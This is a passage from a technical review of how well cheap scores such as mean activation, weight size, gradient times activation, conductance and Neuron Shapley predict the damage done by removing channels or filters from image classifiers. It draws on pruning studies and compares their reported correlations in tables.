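Meyes and colleagues removed filters from the two layers of VGG-19 that mattered most for its accuracy, then retrained the network on ImageNet. It regained most of the lost accuracy within a single round of training, even with up to 80% of a layer's filters gone. The remaining filters could learn to make up for the missing ones. Retraining could also undo an attempt to stop a classifier from relying on hands. If someone removes the channels that detect hands and then retrains the classifier on the same photographs of anglers, the remaining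 channels may learn to detect hands instead.

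## Which ranking best predicts the damage

A score that takes little compute can substitute for removing units only if it ranks them in roughly the same order as the damage their removal causes. Most studies that check this come from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Pruning researchers look for the least important channels, so they need the same ranking as someone looking for the most important ones.

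### Removing every channel once

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) built a reference ranking by removing each channel on its own, recording how much the network's loss changed, and ordering the channels by the size of the change in either direction. Pruning researchers call this kind of ranking an oracle.

They then scored the same channels in cheaper ways. Two of the scores use only activations: the channel's mean activation, and the share of its outputs that are zero, with fewer zeros counting as more important. Another is the average squared weight in the channel's filter. The fourth, the Taylor score, estimates the change in the loss $C$ from gradients:

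$$\Theta = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_p a_p\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial a_p}\right|$$

Here $a_p$ is the channel's activation at position $p$, and $M$ is the number of positions. The formula is gradient times activation, with the loss instead of the class score. The program takes the absolute value for each image before averaging over images, so a channel that helps on some images and hurts on others still gets a high score.

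The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the reference ranking, computed within each layer and averaged over layers. The first four networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on photographs of 102 flower species or 200 bird species.

| Network and dataset | Mean activation | Share of zeros | Weight size | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
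| AlexNet, birds | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

On flowers and birds, mean activation was a fair predictor of the damage. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.57 means that the more active of two randomly chosen channels in a layer is also the more damaging one to remove about 70% of the time. The Taylor score would identify the more damaging channel 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

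On ImageNet, mean activation was almost useless for predicting the damage. One possible explanation is that a network has fewer idle channels when it has to recognise all 1,000 ImageNet classes than when it is adapted to flowers. The flower network still has channels for cars and buildings, but they are rarely active on flowers and do little there, so mean activation easily separates them from the channels in use. Among the channels in use, it may be a poor guide to which matter more.

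The ImageNet result is the closest to Summit's setting, but it comes from one network and 5,000 images, and it uses overall loss and activity averaged over every class. A channel that detects fish scales could have low average activity over all of ImageNet and still be both very active on tench images and necessary for classifying them. The result therefore doesn't show how well a ranking for a single class would predict the damage.

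The gap between the scores also depended on the layer. In the first layer of the VGG-16 for birds, the correlation was 0.95 for the Taylor score and 0.65 for mean activation. In the last convolutional layer, it was 0.77 for both.

Comparing channels from different layers requires rescaling their scores. Across all layers of the same network, the raw Taylor score had a correlation of only 0.14 with the damage, and mean activation had 0.35. After Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, the correlations rose to 0.73 for the Taylor score and 0.64 for mean activation.

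### Larger networks

Three years later, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on three networks trained on ImageNet in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. They multiplied each channel by a gate, which is normally 1 and removes the channel when it is 0. Their new score is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. For one image, that derivative is again the sum of gradient times activation over the channel's positions.

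The main improvement came from placing the gates after batch normalisation, which many modern networks apply after the filter. A score computed before normalisation describes a value that the next layer never receives. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, scores from gates placed after normalisation had a correlation of 0.92 with the reference ranking across all layers, compared with 0.30 for gates placed before it.

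For the ImageNet networks, they measured the damage by setting each filter to zero in turn on a few thousand images. These are the average correlations within layers:

| Network | New gradient score | 2016 Taylor score | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Across all layers of ResNet-101, the 2016 score's correlation with the damage was only 0.29, while the new score's was 0.97. Gradient times activation can be badly wrong for saturated units, but a correlation this high suggests that such errors seldom change the ranking much when only one channel is removed. Molchanov and colleagues didn't include mean activation in the 2019 comparison, so their results don't show whether it does as poorly on newer networks as it did on AlexNet.

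### When one unit can replace another

The reference ranking is based on removing one unit at a time, so it can underrate redundant units. Suppose two units detect the same thing and the network needs only one of them. Removing either one alone does no damage, so the ranking puts both at the bottom, even though removing both would make the network fail.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each unit's contribution over the orders in which the units could join the network. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among the players. Whichever of the two units joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each unit's average is one half.

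| Two invented units | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| The network needs both | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The Shapley value of one half is the wrong prediction for every removal in the table. It is still useful for ranking, because it puts the duplicates above a third unit that always adds 0.1, whereas ranking by single removals puts that unit first. But the Shapley value doesn't distinguish duplicates from units that only work together. It also divides the credit among the copies, so if there were twenty, each would get 0.05 and rank below the third unit.

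Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, separate the two cases in the table with two measures. One compares what the units reveal individually about a target, such as the class, with what they reveal together:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}$$

$I(X_i;Y)$ is the information that unit $i$ alone gives about the target $Y$, and $I(X;Y)$ is the information from all the units. The other measure, $\bar v$, replaces $I(X_i;Y)$ with the information that would be lost if only unit $i$ were removed. For three identical units that each reveal the target, $\bar r$ is 3 and $\bar v$ is 0. If the three on-off units are instead independent and the target depends on whether an odd number of them are on, $\bar r$ is 0 and $\bar v$ is 3.

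In the odd-number case, each unit is on equally often for both classes, so neither its mean activation nor its selectivity indicates that the classifier depends on it. Aggregating activations over any number of images would miss all three units.

Pruning experiments suggest that overlap between units matters in practice. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues found that removing some channels lowered the loss. However, the network stayed more accurate when they first removed the channels that changed the loss least in either direction, rather than those that lowered it. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 with a removal ranking that they measured once, and again with one that they updated after each step. The fixed ranking did clearly worse, because the importance of the remaining channels changed as they removed others.

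Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, looked directly for units that might substitute for a given unit. For each unit, they generated an image that activated it strongly and the rest of its layer as little as possible, then counted how many other units in the layer were even more active on that image. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, class-selective units had more of these possible substitutes, especially in early layers. This could help explain why Morcos and colleagues found that removing selective units did little harm.

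The evidence is indirect because a unit with a larger activation range can be more active on an image than another unit without being able to replace it. In a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, a unit's selectivity was unrelated to its number of rivals.

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 models to test whether the damage just after pruning predicts performance after retraining. For most of the image classifiers, they tried many random ways of removing half the filters in each layer. From a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 upwards, the correlation was negligible. This is a serious problem for pruning, where retraining is routine, but not for explaining a classifier whose weights are fixed.

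### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to whole image classifiers. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ filters and $V(S)$ is the network's performance with only the filters in $S$ working, the value of filter $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is what filter $i$ adds to the set $S$. The rest of the formula averages this first over sets of the same size and then over all sizes. Switching a filter off means replacing its output with its mean output over a set of validation images.

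Performance can be overall accuracy, accuracy on one class or any other measure. A filter's values add up in the same way as the measures, so if all classes have the same number of test images, its value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the individual classes.

Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters before its last layer, so the number of possible sets has more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling:

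- **Random orders:** The program removes filters one at a time in a random order and records how much performance falls at each step. A filter's average fall over many orders is an estimate of its Shapley value.
- **Stopping early:** Once performance drops below a threshold, the program treats the network as dead and gives the remaining filters in that order a fall of zero. This makes the computation nearly ten times faster.
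- **Concentrating on close calls:** The program keeps a confidence interval for each filter. To find the top 100, it continues sampling only the filters whose intervals include the current 100th-highest value.

On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, concentrating on close calls reduced the samples for most filters from around 100,000 each to under 10,000. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from ordinary random sampling. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same approach for networks that learn a series of tasks.

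Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet depended heavily on a very small number of filters. Removing the ten with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing twenty cut it to 8%, and removing thirty, less than 0.2% of the total, reduced it to chance. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou split the 50,000 validation images into halves for validation and testing.

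Many of the top filters were in early layers and responded to simple features such as white areas or vertical stripes. Nearly everything later in the network depends on these layers, so ranking filters by overall accuracy does little to identify the ones that matter for tench. For class rankings, Ghorbani and Zou instead ranked filters by their contribution to accuracy on one class, and excluded the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. They tested carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells. Removing the top 40 filters for a class sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left overall accuracy intact.

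One critical filter for dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, similar to the hand features Summit found for tench. The evidence for the dumbbell filter is better because that filter was selected for the damage its removal caused. However, the description of what it responds to still comes from looking at a handful of images.

On these four classes, removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value did more damage than removing those ranked highest by weight size, response size, or the damage from removing each filter alone. Ranking by response size is close to activation aggregation, so its weaker result counts against using activity to find necessary units. Four chosen classes are too few to show how large the difference usually is.

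Conductance, the contribution score that follows an image from black to full brightness, also predicted the damage less well than Shapley values. Removing filters in order of conductance left Inception-v3 guessing after about 60 filters, twice as many as with Shapley values. For carousels, accuracy was 64% after removing the top ten filters by conductance and 20% after removing the top ten by Shapley value. With twenty filters removed, it was 40% and 8%. Ghorbani and Zou report that the two methods needed a similar number of passes through the network.

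The comparison favours Shapley values because their calculation uses the same kind of removal as the test. They give a more thorough reference ranking than single removals do, but are less suitable as a quick substitute for removing units. Replacing outputs with their means may also make the damage look larger than setting them to zero would, as it did in the experiments by Morcos and colleagues.

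Changing the performance measure can change the ranking considerably. Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by how much they help an attacker mislead the network with tiny changes to an image. The correlation between this ranking and the one for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3. Removing the top 16 filters blocked almost all of the original attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy from 74% to 67%. With conductance, blocking as many attacks meant removing 20 filters, which lowered accuracy to 53%.

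### Recent tests of other rankings

Ranking by weight size is convenient because it needs no images. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues found an overlap of at most about 25% between the largest 10% of weights and the 10% whose removal did the most damage. They ranked single weights rather than channels, and a filter contains many weights, so this result can't be compared directly with the correlations for weight size in the pruning studies. Chance probably also affects the order of the damage ranking, because removing one weight changes few predictions, if any.

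The large weights mattered much more as a group. Some ways of altering the top 10% lowered accuracy by 45% to 80%, compared with 3% to 7% for random changes. When Chen and colleagues deleted the top 10% and retrained the network, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below its original level. They traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the network recovered almost fully after losing the other large weights.

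*NeurFlow* measures damage inside the network instead of at its output. For each neuron, it records which image patches activate the neuron most, then removes neurons from the previous layer and counts how many of those patches change. Scores from integrated gradients, computed by raising activations from zero in small steps, correlated strongly with the number of patches that changed. This supports using the scores to trace links between layers, but the patches that activate a neuron most can change without affecting the predicted class.

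In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) compared rankings by masking the neurons that each one placed at the top. They reported that their own method found the most critical neurons on four tasks. They studied LLaVA and Qwen, which take images and text as input and produce text, so the result may not hold for image classifiers.

### Scores, costs and results

The table below shows how strongly each score correlates with the damage from removing single units. The correlations are averages within layers, except for class selectivity, where they cover whole networks. "Adapted networks" are the four that continued training on flowers or birds. The cells for Summit's two scores are blank because Hohman and colleagues did not test them against removals.

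| Score | Cost | What it captures | How well it predicted damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit's activation count | One forward pass per image | How often a channel is among the most active in its layer | |
| Summit's PageRank score | A forward pass per image, plus a separate map for each pair of linked channels | Activity and links to other active channels | |
| Mean activation | One forward pass per image | Average strength of response | 0.51 to 0.65 in adapted networks; 0.09 in AlexNet on ImageNet |
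| Share of zeros | One forward pass per image | How often a channel responds at all | 0.35 to 0.54 in adapted networks; −0.06 in AlexNet on ImageNet |
| Class selectivity | One forward pass per image, for every class | Preference for one class | 0.10 on MNIST; −0.43 on CIFAR-10 |
| Weight size of a channel | No images needed | Size of the filter's weights | 0.17 to 0.36 in adapted networks; 0.57 to 0.74 in four ImageNet networks |
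| Gradient times activation | One forward and one backward pass per image | Estimated effect of setting the channel to zero | 0.60 to 0.81 in adapted networks; 0.58 in AlexNet on ImageNet; 0.85 to 0.97 in three later networks, measured after batch normalisation |
| Conductance | A forward and a backward pass for each step from baseline to image | Contribution relative to a baseline image | About 60 filters removed before Inception-v3 was guessing |
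| Removing one unit | A run through the test images for every unit | What the network needs while all other units work | Exact for single removals; weaker than Neuron Shapley for groups of filters on four classes |
| Neuron Shapley | Up to thousands of sampled removals per filter | Average loss as other filters go missing too | 30 filters removed before Inception-v3 was guessing |
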